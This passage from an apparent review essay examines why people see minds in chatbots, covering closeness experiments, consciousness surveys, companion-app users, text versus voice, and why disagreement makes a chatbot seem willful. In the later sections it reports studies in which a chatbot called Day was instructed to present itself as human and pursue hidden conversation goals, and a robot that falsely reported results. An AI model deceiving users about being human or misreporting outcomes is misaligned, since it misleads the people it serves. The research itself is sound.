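This result is striking for the sender's part of the hyperpersonal model because a language model with a one-sentence prompt presented itself more appealingly than people did, and every personal detail it gave was invented. But the students in the laboratory were answering quickly and not trying especially hard to make a friend. The result also doesn't show that text creates more closeness than meeting in person, since every conversation was in text.

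Average closeness across both kinds of answer fell from 4.17 to 3.72 when they were labelled as AI. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that claim, but the statistical support for "only" is weaker. It requires the AI's advantage to be significantly larger under the human label than under the AI label, and the test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.155).

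People still grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. Closeness rose by 1.03 points during the main questions when the partner was labelled an AI, compared with 1.21 when the partner was labelled human. Judging by these figures, more than half of the final gap between the labels was already there after three warm-up questions about name, home and studies. Much of the label's effect therefore seems to be an expectation that people brought with them and kept, like the false expectations in Epley and Kruger's experiments. People also wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, about 182 words on average compared with 198, and those who wrote more tended to feel closer.

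The AI label may have been more damaging than usual because the partner shared a treasured childhood memory, which is touching from a student but obviously made up when it comes from a program. The label might do less damage to a chatbot that talked about Daniel's memories instead of inventing its own.

Szczuka and colleagues found that people did not feel significantly closer to a match described as a person than to one described as an AI, nor were they significantly more interested in friendship, love or sex. The 307 people in the analysis, from Germany and Canada, had been told that a new matchmaking algorithm would find them a partner. They answered ten personal questions and then read their supposed match's answers, which ChatGPT had written and which were the same in both conditions. The best predictor of closeness was how much people liked the answers.

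The finding that the words mattered and the label didn't is weaker evidence for the habit account than it looks, because Szczuka and colleagues compared the two groups after statistically controlling for how much people liked the answers. Participants with an "AI" match had rated the same answers as less natural, humanlike, conscious and lifelike, and within that group, people who found their match more natural, conscious and lifelike liked the answers more. The label may therefore have reduced closeness by making the answers less likeable, and controlling for liking would hide that effect.

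Many participants may also have barely noticed the label. Szczuka and colleagues excluded 192 of their 543 recruits for misidentifying whether their match was a human or an AI. In Lew and Walther's study, 115 of 485 recruits could not correctly recall what Ro was. Some of these people were probably careless, but others may have read the text without paying much attention to who had supposedly written it, as the habit account would predict.

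The two studies of closeness conflict less than they seem to. The label effect in Kleinert and colleagues' trial was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily go undetected in a study of 307 people. Their participants also believed that someone was answering them live, whereas Szczuka and colleagues' participants read a finished profile. The label probably lowers closeness a little in a first conversation, but it clearly doesn't prevent it.

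### People and machines across 146 studies

How differently people respond to human and machine partners depends on what researchers measure. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of 146 studies comparing a human partner with a chatbot, robot or other artificial partner that performed equally well. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number here means a lower score with the machine.

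People told machines about as much about themselves as they told humans (0.03) and relied on them about as much (−0.02). Their ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy also did not differ significantly (−0.16). But they behaved less generously towards machines (−0.65), liked them less (−0.35) and held them less responsible for outcomes (−0.51).

Agency, which Zhou and colleagues define as the capacity to start events intentionally, is the measure closest to mind attribution. People attributed less of it to machines than to humans (−0.71). The gap was very large face to face (−1.25) but much smaller, and not significant, in computer-mediated contact (−0.37). This fits the idea that people more easily take a machine for an agent when fewer cues reveal that it is a machine. But only seven studies were computer-mediated, so the true gap in that medium could be anywhere from almost nothing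 to fairly large.

The habit account fits the findings on self-disclosure and trust well but those on generosity and responsibility poorly. A rival account, James Blascovich's threshold model of social influence, fits the mixed results somewhat better. In this model, automatic reactions are the same towards people and equally realistic machines, but deliberate social responses are stronger when people believe the partner is human. Sharing money and assigning blame are deliberate, so the model predicts the gaps between human and machine partners on both. It fits less well with self-disclosure, which also involves some deliberation but showed no gap.

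In six studies where the partners had opposing aims, people were more satisfied after dealing with a machine than with a person (0.49). Lew and Walther cite earlier research in which uncooperative people annoyed participants more than uncooperative robots did. These findings suggest that opposition from a machine may hurt less, though losing a game isn't the same as hearing that a business plan won't work.

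None of the studies that Zhou and colleagues included used generative AI, and most involved a single short interaction. The averages across these studies are a baseline that predates current chatbots, many of which converse far better than the scripted programs and robots tested.

### Knowing and responding at the same time

Rupprechter and colleagues try to combine the social response with the knowledge that the partner is a machine. In their framework, a chatbot's features affect how users perceive it, these perceptions affect how users communicate with it, and the communication can lead to attachment. Cues such as humor or a well-timed reply automatically give users a sense that someone is there, while users' beliefs about chatbots also shape their perception. They compare the result to virtual reality, where a person can feel afraid on a virtual crane while knowing that the floor is solid.

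The framework fits the findings well, but it may be too flexible. The belief route can explain cases where a label changes people's responses, and the cue route can explain cases where it doesn't. Until someone specifies when each route should dominate, almost any result will be compatible with the framework. Rupprechter and colleagues acknowledge that its parts still need testing.

They also give a reason to distrust some of the evidence that talking to a chatbot creates attachment. Some questionnaires about Replika, a companion chatbot, measure the conversation with statements such as "Interactions with my Replika are reciprocal and mutual" and "My Replika is like a friend". The second statement already describes a bond, so, as you'd expect, answers to such a questionnaire predict attachment strongly, with an effect of 0.74 in one study. When researchers instead measured what users did,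 the effect was about 0.20.

### How much of the hyperpersonal model survives

The receiver's part of the model has the best support. As with human partners, a few paragraphs of text are enough to make people feel closer to a partner they believe is a machine, and their prior expectations affect how close they feel afterwards. It is less certain whether people idealize a chatbot, because people can feel close to a partner without overestimating its qualities. None of these experiments measured the breadth and intensity of people's impressions, as Dunham and Hancock did with human pairs.

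The sender's part still applies, but training and prompts take the place of a person's choices. The channel's part is plausible but largely untested, since Lew and Walther's work on delays of 8 and 40 seconds is limited evidence about a chatbot that someone can confide in every night for a year.

The largest gap in the evidence is feedback, the process in which a user's own words help to produce the reply that the user then credits to the partner. Lew and Walther, Kleinert and colleagues, and Szczuka and colleagues all used text written in advance, so participants could not influence it. A real chatbot adapts to every message, so the experiments may underestimate how close people come to feel over many conversations.

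How close people feel to a chatbot is also a poor measure of how much of a mind they see in it. In Szczuka and colleagues' study, labelling the match as an AI made it seem less conscious but did not detectably reduce closeness, at least after adjusting for liking. Many of the companion users in *She's Like a Person but Better* were deeply attached to chatbots they did not believe were sentient.

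## How much mind do users see in chatbots, and does text or voice show more of it?

Researchers have also asked people directly how much of a mind they see in a chatbot. Most say it can think fairly well but intends and feels very little. Users of companion chatbots often see more of a mind in them.

### What surveys find

In the best-known survey, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), 300 US adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience in mid-2023 on a scale from 1 (it clearly has none) to 100 (it clearly has some). Of these, 67% chose a number above 1, and people who used such tools more often tended to choose higher numbers. The 67% includes anyone who thought the idea extremely unlikely but chose 3 because nobody can be certain, so it doesn't show that most people believe language models have conscious experiences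 "just like humans", as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported.

In a follow-up, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. A majority (57%) again chose a number above 1, but most ratings were low, with an average of 21.5 and a median of 6. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. Intelligence ratings averaged 59 out of 100, and experience ratings 12.

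The share of people who saw no consciousness in ChatGPT rose from 33% to 43% between the two surveys. People in the second survey also took a quiz with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, but the quiz probably doesn't explain the rise, because those who took it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher consciousness ratings than those who took it afterwards. The two samples may have differed in other ways, so the rise is weak evidence that the public has become more sceptical.

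Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar split between thinking and feeling in 529 people's ratings of ChatGPT. They rated its capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity to feel below that of everything except robots.

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, using a seven-point scale (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups, which they called cognitive (average rating 4.60), emotional (1.75) and physiological (1.12).

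The "emotional" group also includes having intentions and free will. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated five questions from the cognitive group and five from the emotional group with 604 new participants.

| Capacities | November 2024 (out of 7) | August 2025 (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, computing, knowing, remembering, having intelligence | 5.58 | 5.22 |
| Having free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs, self-awareness | 2.14 | 2.19 |

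People who readily agree that a language model reasons and remembers still tend to deny that it intends or believes anything. For example, a user whose chatbot has just criticized a business plan will probably grant that the model worked something out, but if asked in a survey, would probably say that it had no wish to object.

### What changes people's answers

The 2024 survey had participants read a short description of ChatGPT and did not have them talk to it. The results therefore can't establish what Colombatto told the University of Waterloo they show, that a conversation alone can make people see a mind in something very different from themselves. Frequent users saw more of a mind in ChatGPT, but this is only a correlation, and people may use ChatGPT more because they see a mind in it.

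Experiments give better evidence. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four, using models that included ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others chatted with one live. Even brief exposure raised ratings of agency and sometimes of experience, according to the team's summary on QOSHE, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), which doesn't give the size of the increase. Colombatto and colleagues cite evidence that as few as three answers can be enough.

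Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than live chat did. Many participants who chatted live asked plain factual questions, as they might with a search engine, whereas the researchers' examples could show humour, creativity or unusual reasoning. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a consistent finding from an earlier survey, in which a model seemed conscious mainly because it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion, and less because it seemed knowledgeable. However, the same cue could make a model seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another. If a chatbot writes "I'm worried about this plan", some users may find it caring while others find it fake.

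What people have heard about chatbots also affects how much mind they see in them. In 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes, before answering questions. The videos shared a narrator and an introduction to how language models learn, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as potential companions. People who saw the companion video rated the 40 capacities 2.76 on average, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities each rose by about half a point, while ratings of bodily ones did not change. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, perhaps because ratings of feeling and will were already close to the bottom of the scale.

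Some participants may have just repeated what the narrator had told them. To check this, Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, and the difference remained. It appeared again in August 2025. People could still have guessed what sort of answer the video called for, so the experiment is better evidence that a message changes what people report than that it changes what they believe. Stone found no effect when he varied whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors for a language model. The results may differ because a choice of metaphor is a much weaker influence than a video that argues for companionship.

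Using a model can also lower the ratings. In the 2025 experiment, participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious model whose prewritten answers were often wrong or self-contradictory. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models after working with Theta rated their cognitive capacities at 5.41 out of 7, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them first. The tool group showed a similar drop, but the difference across all participants was not significant. Ratings of will and feeling stayed about the same.

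Banks and Li recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had them chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a character on the companion app Replika. Half first read that Jackie thinks and offers connection "based on their deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that Jackie is a program with no mind or emotion behind it. Before the chat, participants gave AI in general 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Afterwards they gave Jackie 3.92 and 2.29, so the chat evidently did not persuade them that Jackie had feelings.

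The description made little difference to how much mind people saw. Compared with their earlier ratings of AI in general, people who read that Jackie had a mind rated its experience 0.11 points higher, and people who read that it had none rated it 0.22 points lower, but the difference between these changes was not statistically significant. Those who read that Jackie had a mind found it easier to imagine feeling in step with it as a companion, but not to imagine it inspiring or improving them. These results are only tentative and need testing in a larger experiment, because each group had just 23 people and there was little evidence that they had absorbed the descriptions.

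The findings on familiarity seem to conflict. Frequent users see more mind in chatbots than occasional users do, and exposure to chatbots in experiments raises ratings of mind, yet ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell between 2024 and 2025 as more people became used to them. One explanation is that a first impressive reply raises people's ratings, and months of errors and routine requests lower them again. If so, the people who keep giving high ratings may be those who use chatbots for personal conversation or who saw a mind in them from the start. A study that followed the same people from their first conversation could distinguish between these possibilities.

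### Attachment without belief in a mind

Companion users are the best group for seeing whether closeness to a chatbot comes with belief in its mind. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users scored much higher than ChatGPT users on love for their chatbot (by 1.31 standard deviations), how much mind they saw in it (1.19) and how sentient they rated it (1.09).

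Across the two groups, attachment and mind attribution go together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. People choose their chatbot, and Replika users also scored higher on a general tendency to see human qualities in machines. Replika's makers give it a face and a personality and market it as a companion.

Users can feel a strong bond with a chatbot without believing that it has human qualities. Only 27.7% of the Replika users said that any existing AI is sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. When Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 people from each group, about half of the Replika users credited their chatbot with genuine human qualities. The others felt a strong bond but were unsure about those qualities or denied them. "Bounded personhood", the term for a strong bond combined with such doubt or denial, therefore describes only some devoted users.

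A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but said he was "not ready" to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions. A 23-year-old man who used ChatGPT doubted that it was alive, but said he would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". Most interviewees said the conversation felt real while it was happening, but that when they stopped to think, they recognized it could not be. Their accounts support Banks and Li's suggestion that people may see a mind during a conversation and deny it afterwards. If so, surveys understate how much mind users see in a chatbot as they read its replies.

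One woman asked her Replika whether, if he loved her unconditionally, he should advise her to delete the app. He answered that he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. She was "heartbroken", as she might have been if a person had rejected her, and begged him to forgive her. Then she erased the exchange from his memory, which is possible only with software.

Another woman had nightmares after her Replika produced a scene of sexualized violence. She said that when Replikas say hurtful things, "this is not them" but "programming they don't control". She attributed the kind replies to her companion and the cruel ones to the software, although the same system had written both. This looks like idealization, and it lets a user keep a flattering picture of the chatbot whatever it says. A user who sees a mind in a chatbot may therefore not see it in every reply, especially an unwelcome one.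 A 71-year-old man who also used Replika warned that such a companion removes the need to negotiate, because "everything about her echoes everything from you".

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, which avoided the problem of people choosing their own chatbot. Of these, 155 completed the study. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference disappeared by the end.

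People in the chatbot group differed a great deal in how humanlike they found Replika, as measured by questions about experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness. Those who began with a stronger wish to connect saw it as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). People who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends (0.52), usually a good one. Using a mediation analysis, Guingrich and Graziano estimated that about 57% of the link between wanting to connect and reporting an impact ran through how humanlike people found Replika.

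That figure is correlational evidence, because the researchers assigned people to a chatbot but could not assign them a wish for company or a tendency to see minds. The people who anthropomorphized Replika most also did not differ in social health on a separate 18-item scale. They may have overestimated how much the chatbot affected them, or the effects may have been too specific for the scale to detect.

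Loneliness did not predict how humanlike people found Replika (a correlation of 0.03). In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs (2025) found that loneliness predicted how much experience, but not how much agency, people saw in language models, and that this link depended on how much they had used such models before. Wanting company at a particular moment may matter more than being lonely in general, since some lonely people have stopped looking for contact.

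Participants also attributed some mind to the word games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent, as Guingrich and Graziano suggest. People who saw more mind in the games also tended to report a larger social impact from them (a correlation of 0.33). Some people may give high ratings to whatever a researcher asks about, which would inflate the correlations for the chatbot as well.

### The case for voice

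In research on how people judge one another, Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley found that people see less of a mind in written words than in spoken ones. This is the main objection to the idea that users see an independent mind in a chatbot because it uses text. If typed messages produced a strong impression of a mind, people should see at least as much mind in writing as in speech.

*Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016) asked people to judge whether a human or a computer had created a speech. Of the people who heard a set of speeches by humans, 80.8% correctly said that a human had written them. Of those who read the same words, only 53.6% did, little better than guessing. People were also more likely to credit a human with writing a computer-generated script when they heard a human speak it than when they read it.

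The result depended on the voice rather than on the number of cues. Watching the speaker in a subtitled video without hearing the voice was no better than reading, and a voice without natural changes of pace and intonation had no advantage either. Schroeder and Epley argue that these changes let listeners hear someone thinking, for example when a speaker slows down before a difficult point.

Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) then studied disagreement in *The Humanizing Voice*. People explained their views on divisive issues and political candidates, and evaluators either heard the explanations or read transcripts. Evaluators who disagreed with a speaker found that person less thoughtful when they read the transcript than when they heard the explanation. On a measure of "human uniqueness", which covers qualities such as being rational and refined, the gap was about 0.55 standard deviations,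 a medium effect. The researchers expected the gap mainly under disagreement, because people already tend to assume that those who agree with them have thought the matter through.

If this result applies to chatbots, it counts against the idea that text makes pushback seem to come from a separate mind. Human speakers seemed least thoughtful to people who disagreed with them and read their words instead of hearing them, and a user who disagrees with a chatbot's typed objection is in the same position. On this evidence, a user who reads "I don't think this will work" should see less of a mind behind it than a user who hears it.

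### How the findings might fit together

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Hancock and Dunham asked what a partner's personality was like, while Schroeder and Epley asked whether the author was human, or how capable of thought the author seemed. A reader can think that an opponent is extremely stubborn and also doubt that the opponent has thought very hard.

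This limits what the hyperpersonal model can explain about chatbots. The model explains how readers fill in their impression of a partner they already believe has a mind, but not why they would start to see a mind in a program. That perception has to come mostly from the chatbot's words, or the user has to expect a mind from the start.

Text may also make humans seem to have less of a mind and machines more of one. It hides a person's voice, which is evidence of thinking, and a robot's stiff movements or flat synthetic voice, which are evidence that it isn't thinking. The 53.6% result fits this, since readers were close to guessing. So does the smaller gap in perceived agency that Zhou and colleagues found when people dealt with a partner through a computer.

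On this view, text makes a chatbot seem to have more of a mind only while its voice would reveal that it is a machine. Current voice systems pause, change pace and vary their intonation, the features that Schroeder and Epley found to matter. If listeners respond to these features as they do in human speech, a chatbot should now seem to have more of a mind when it speaks than when it types. But listeners might discount the features once they know that software produces them.

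Another difference is that the people in Schroeder and Epley's experiments judged monologues, which are the same for every audience, while a chatbot's reply picks up details from the user's own message. If the model writes that a user's business plan assumes 40 customers a day in a town of 900 people, the user has some evidence that it processed the plan, with or without a voice. Lew and Walther found that attentive replies made a shop's representative seem more competent, whether people thought it was a human or a chatbot. They did not compare text with voice, so it is uncertain whether a reply specific to the user's message makes up for the lack of a voice.

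Language models also write far better than they did in 2016. The usual measure is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge had five minutes with both at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA.

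These judges didn't need to hear a voice to believe that they were typing to a person. But without the detailed character instructions, GPT-4.5 was judged human only 36% of the time, so a great deal depended on the style of its messages. Ordinary chatbots don't usually pretend to be shy young people, and their users know that they are programs. Passing the test also shows only that judges took the model for a human. A user can be certain that a chatbot is a machine and still wonder whether it thinks, as many of the companion users did.

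The success of such models could even make text a weaker sign of a mind. Readers in 2016 had good reason to think that a fluent, personal speech came from a person, and they still did little better than guess. Readers now know that software can produce such a speech in seconds. A repeat of the experiment today might show that people are more suspicious of human writing as well as more willing to accept a machine's.

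### Text and voice with real chatbots

The largest comparison of typed and spoken chatbots is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). In this four-week trial, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

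People who talked to the chatbot tended to be less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. With either medium, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. People chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. On average, the text conversations contained more signs of emotion than the voice conversations.

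These results don't fit the simple explanation that voice makes people more attached by revealing more of a mind. They fit the hyperpersonal model somewhat better, since it predicts that people can open up more when they only type. But Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people, not mind attribution. A user can depend on a chatbot that seems mindless, just as the man with the virtual child loved it while doubting that it had thoughts. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can compare text with voice but can't show how either compares with using no chatbot.

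None of these studies directly tested the question by having a chatbot respond to something people had just said, varying whether it agreed with them, and presenting the same reply in text or aloud. The experiments on voice and disagreement used human speakers, the trial that used both text and voice didn't measure mind attribution, and the exposure experiments with language models didn't compare replies that agreed with replies that objected.

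Such a study would also need separate questions about whether the chatbot meant to object and whether it reached its verdict independently of what users had told it. To measure the second, a researcher could ask users how likely the chatbot would have been to raise the same objection if they had sounded more confident.

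## Why does disagreement make a chatbot seem to have a will of its own?

A user who thinks the chatbot would have criticized their business plan no matter what they said is close to believing it has a will of its own. Several older lines of research suggest why an objection might prompt this thought when praise would not. Most of that research studied people, games, gadgets or robots, so applying it to a language model requires some inference.

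### Stepping out of a role

A waiter who recommends the fish may just be doing his job, but if he says the fish isn't good today, the customer learns something about him.

In 1961 the psychologists Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen tested this idea with recorded interviews. Students heard a man apply to become either an astronaut, a job said to suit people who need little company, or a submariner, said to suit people who get on with everyone. The students were unsure what he was really like when he seemed to fit the job. They were more confident when he sounded solitary as a would-be submariner or sociable as a would-be astronaut, and took this to be his true character.

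Jones and Davis developed the idea into a theory in 1965, and Harold Kelley later described the reasoning in more general terms. People discount one possible cause of an action when another could also explain it, and they attribute the action more to the person when the person acted despite an obstacle.

An assistant's role is to help and comply, so if a chatbot praises a user's business plan, the user can easily explain the praise by assuming that the developers trained it to please. An objection such as "I don't think this will work" is harder to explain that way, so the user looks for a cause in the chatbot itself. If this is right, an objection is more striking when it comes from a sycophantic chatbot, because that chatbot usually agrees.

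The prediction depends on what role the user thinks the chatbot has. Someone who has asked for a brutal critique expects objections, so praise would be the reply that makes the chatbot seem to have a will of its own.

People also discount less than they should under the theory. In 1967 Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Students who knew that the writer had been assigned a side still tended to think he partly believed what he wrote. Similarly, a user who knows that hidden instructions told the model to be critical may still read the criticism as the model's own opinion.

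### Surprise

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people see human qualities in things mainly because ideas about humans come easily to mind, people want company, and people want to explain and predict what happens around them. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley illustrates the wish to explain with a car. The driver doesn't think about the car when it starts, but gets angry when it won't and treats it as if it had a mind.

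*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes five studies by Waytz and his colleagues on this third reason. In a survey, the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more of a mind they attributed to them. This is only a correlation, and people who see a mind in their computer may remember its failures better. In three experiments, people attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. Brain scans also showed more activity in regions associated with thinking about minds.

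In one experiment, people watched videos of a robot, and researchers paid some of them to predict what it would do. The paid group saw the robot as more humanlike. Because the researchers chose that group at random, wanting to predict the robot seems to have been enough to make it look more like a person.

Losing control may have a similar effect. Waytz cites a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson in which people described marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely said that the marbles intended anything, while those who didn't control it said so significantly more often. A chatbot that does what the user asks is a little like a marble the user controls, and the user loses that control when the chatbot pushes back.

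However, surprise and disagreement don't always occur together. A user who thinks their plan is hopeless will be surprised if the chatbot praises it, and a user who has heard the same objection four times won't be surprised to hear it again. A reply of random letters would be more surprising than either, but hardly anyone would see a will in it. Surprise makes people look for an explanation, but they won't always conclude that the chatbot has a mind.

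### Bad news

People are also more likely to look for someone behind an event when the event is bad. Carey Morewedge showed this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). Some participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They did not know whether their partner was a human or a computer. They guessed "human" more often after an unusually unfavourable offer than after an unusually favourable one.

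People took unfair offers as a sign of a human partner even when human partners had no money at stake, so human greed doesn't fully explain the pattern. In two further experiments, people gambled while another participant, who had no stake in the result, may have influenced it. They suspected that person's influence most when they lost, although they knew wins and losses were equally likely.

Morewedge also wanted to know whether people reacted to the outcome being bad or to it being unexpected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*. He concluded that the bias did not depend on how likely people thought the event was. If so, a bad outcome can suggest an agent even when it isn't surprising.

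In the five experiments in *Bad is freer than good*, people attributed more free will to negative actions and outcomes than to positive ones, whether or not morality or intent was involved.

These findings imply that disagreement should suggest less of a will when it is welcome. Most people would be unhappy to hear from a chatbot that their business plan won't work, but a student who says "I'm sure I failed" would be glad to hear "I disagree. Your proof is correct." Both replies contradict the user equally flatly, but few people would ask who was behind the second.

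Morewedge's participants had to guess whether an agent was involved, whereas a chatbot user already knows that a program wrote the reply. A user who looks for someone to blame may well blame the company. Opposition from a machine may also feel less personal, as the pooled results from Zhou and colleagues suggested.

### Robots that cheat

Experiments with robots are closer to the chatbot case, because participants can see that their opponent is a machine. In 2010, Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that either played fairly or cheated in one of two ways. It claimed to have won rounds it had lost, or it changed its hand gesture after seeing the player's. People attributed more mental states to the robot when it cheated. However, they often took the false claims for a malfunction, while they saw the change of gesture as deliberate.

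The gesture change also involved an extra movement, which might have made the robot seem more alive. In 2015 Litoiu and colleagues addressed this by having the robot change its gesture to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to notice the change, and to protest, when the robot cheated to win. Their reactions evidently depended partly on whether the movement went against them, not just on its being unexpected. However, noticing and protesting don't show that people attributed a mind to the robot.

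In an experiment described in Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, a robot called Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Here too, most of the 40 students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% held it at least somewhat morally accountable, less than they would a person but more than a vending machine. Robovie wronged all the students, so the experiment doesn't show how much less accountable an honest robot would have seemed.

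The false announcements in the rock-paper-scissors game are the closest match to a text chatbot, which can oppose people only with words. An objection has to make some sense before it can look deliberate. If a chatbot insists that a town of 900 people has 9,000, the user will probably think it has made an error, which doesn't require a will.

### The wording of an objection

The wording of pushback may itself suggest a will, because objections often include the word "I", as in "I don't think" or "I can't agree". Praise such as "Great plan!" often doesn't need it.

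In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted humanlike wording in chatbot replies into 17 types. One type, "rights and autonomy claims", covers wording in which a model asserts its independence or its limits, such as a reply containing the phrase "I cannot agree with them". Two researchers coded 2,000 replies from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, half of them chosen because they contained words such as "I" and "we". They also coded replies to 100 prompts, written to draw out humanlike language, from four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o.

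The model produced that phrase when the researchers asked how it would resist being forced to say something it disagreed with. It was not disagreeing with a user, and the question had already supplied both the disagreement and the resistance. The same type also includes a refusal that begins "As an AI language model, I cannot promote or indulge". A user had asked for the traits of SpongeBob SquarePants and a video game character who were going to fight, and the model said that encouraging violence went against its programming. Users might easily react in opposite ways to a phrase that claims an opinion and one that attributes a refusal to programming.

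Karami and colleagues coded what the models wrote but did not measure how users reacted. Their reading is generous, as they say themselves. For example, they count "I see", at the start of advice about a blocked website, as a hint that the model has a body. Their work shows that chatbots produce the language of a speaker with views and limits, but it can't show that this language makes users see a will in the chatbot.

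### A chatbot with its own agenda

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) contains the most detailed reports from users. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers built. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole chat history and wrote goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages with those goals in its instructions. Day discussed one subject in depth in some weeks, while in others it changed the subject often and could say it was bored. Participants had agreed to talk to an AI, but the researchers told Day to present itself as human.

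Half of the participants (11 of 22) felt at times that Day had its own agenda, mainly because it kept asking questions. One woman said she felt pushed and needed time to relax. This figure is therefore better evidence about who controls a conversation than about disagreement.

The participants were also right, in a sense, because Day did have an agenda, which one model had written and another was following. They couldn't tell from the chat whose agenda it was. When the researchers showed them the goals at the end of the study, all 22 saw their conversations differently, and one called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Even after seeing the goals, participants said that Day had "wanted" depth or "decided" to move on.

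In a few cases, Day resisted users more directly. When a man tried to drop a subject, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." This startled him, and he recalled it as one of the first moments when Day seemed different. Another participant was trying to provoke Day when it refused to go along. She found this interesting "because it usually is very agreeable", which is the same reasoning as in the astronaut experiment.

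One woman said that Day had a mind of its own because it told her it was more curious about something else. ChatGPT had agreed with her when she was upset, which kept her spiraling. Another woman asked Day to call her boyfriend her "partner", but Day kept writing "boyfriend" and explained that "partner" felt too formal. This seemed willful, probably partly because Day gave a reason. Without one, she might have thought it was a bug.

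Persistence could also have the opposite effect. Eight participants said that Day felt fake when it kept returning to the same subjects, and Yun and colleagues write that repetition made it seem like a scripted pattern rather than an intentional partner. One would expect this if surprise matters, because a chatbot that always brings up law school is easy to predict.

The study had no version of Day that followed the user's lead without goals of its own for comparison. Day's human persona may also have produced much of the effect, since a chatbot that claims to have eaten pizza suggests a life of its own before it objects to anything. Most participants were in their twenties, and the researchers found them through personal contacts.

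### Companions that disagree

People in long relationships with chatbots sometimes welcome disagreement. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants saw more agency in companions that disagreed with them. Some described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Others said a companion seemed more authentic when it became angry or frustrated because they had questioned its agency.

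A user may value a companion's disagreement because it makes the affection more credible. If the chatbot can say no, its "I love you" no longer looks like compliance. The user would then be extending the reasoning about roles from one objection to everything else the chatbot writes. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and their participants had all formed close relationships with a chatbot, so people who saw disagreement as a nuisance or a glitch may be missing from the study. The survey also could not measure mind attribution in every participant. The researchers removed the questions about humanlike qualities from the version posted in two forums, where those questions had raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious.

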